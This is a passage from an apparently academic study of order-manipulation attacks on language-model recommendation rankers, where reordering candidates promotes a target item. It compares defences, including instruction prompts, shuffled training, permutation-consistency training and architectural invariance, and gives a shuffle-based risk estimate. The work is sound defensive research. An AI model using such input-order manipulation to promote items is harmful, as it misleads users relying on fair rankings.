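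Zhang and colleagues tried five instructions telling the model to ignore the input order, but promo@5 stayed between 12.0 and 13.0 percent. Training on shuffled lists left it at 11.7 percent. Two stronger defences worked. Permutation-consistency training scores each list in two random orders and penalises the model when the score distributions differ. Architectural invariance changes the model's attention and position numbering so that the input order cannot affect the scores. The table gives ranking quality, measured by NDCG over the top ten, followed by promo@5.

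| Ranker | Films | Books | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.829, 12.0% | 0.618, 48.0% | 0.449, 29.7% |
| Permutation-consistency training | 0.777, 0.7% | 0.552, 6.7% | 0.424, 4.7% |
| Architectural invariance | 0.784, 0.0% | 0.510, 0.0% | 0.424, 0.3% |

Both defences lower ranking quality. On books, consistency training preserves more quality than architectural invariance but leaves 6.7 percent of targets open to promotion. On films and fashion, architectural invariance is at least as good on both quality and resistance to promotion. Scoring every film separately also prevents the attack, but it lowers quality further, to 0.763.

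Some loss of quality may be avoidable. A T5 model that reads the list in both directions reached 0.876 on films, better than the undefended ranker, and cut promo@5 to 5.7 percent. It also differed in size, training loss and scoring method, so reading in both directions may not explain these results.

An evaluator can estimate the risk without running the attack or choosing a target item, by shuffling the candidates several times and computing Kendall's τ between the resulting rankings. Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between average τ and promo@5 was −0.974, or −0.776 after controlling for the dataset. A strong relation is expected, since reordering can promote an item only if it changes the ranking.
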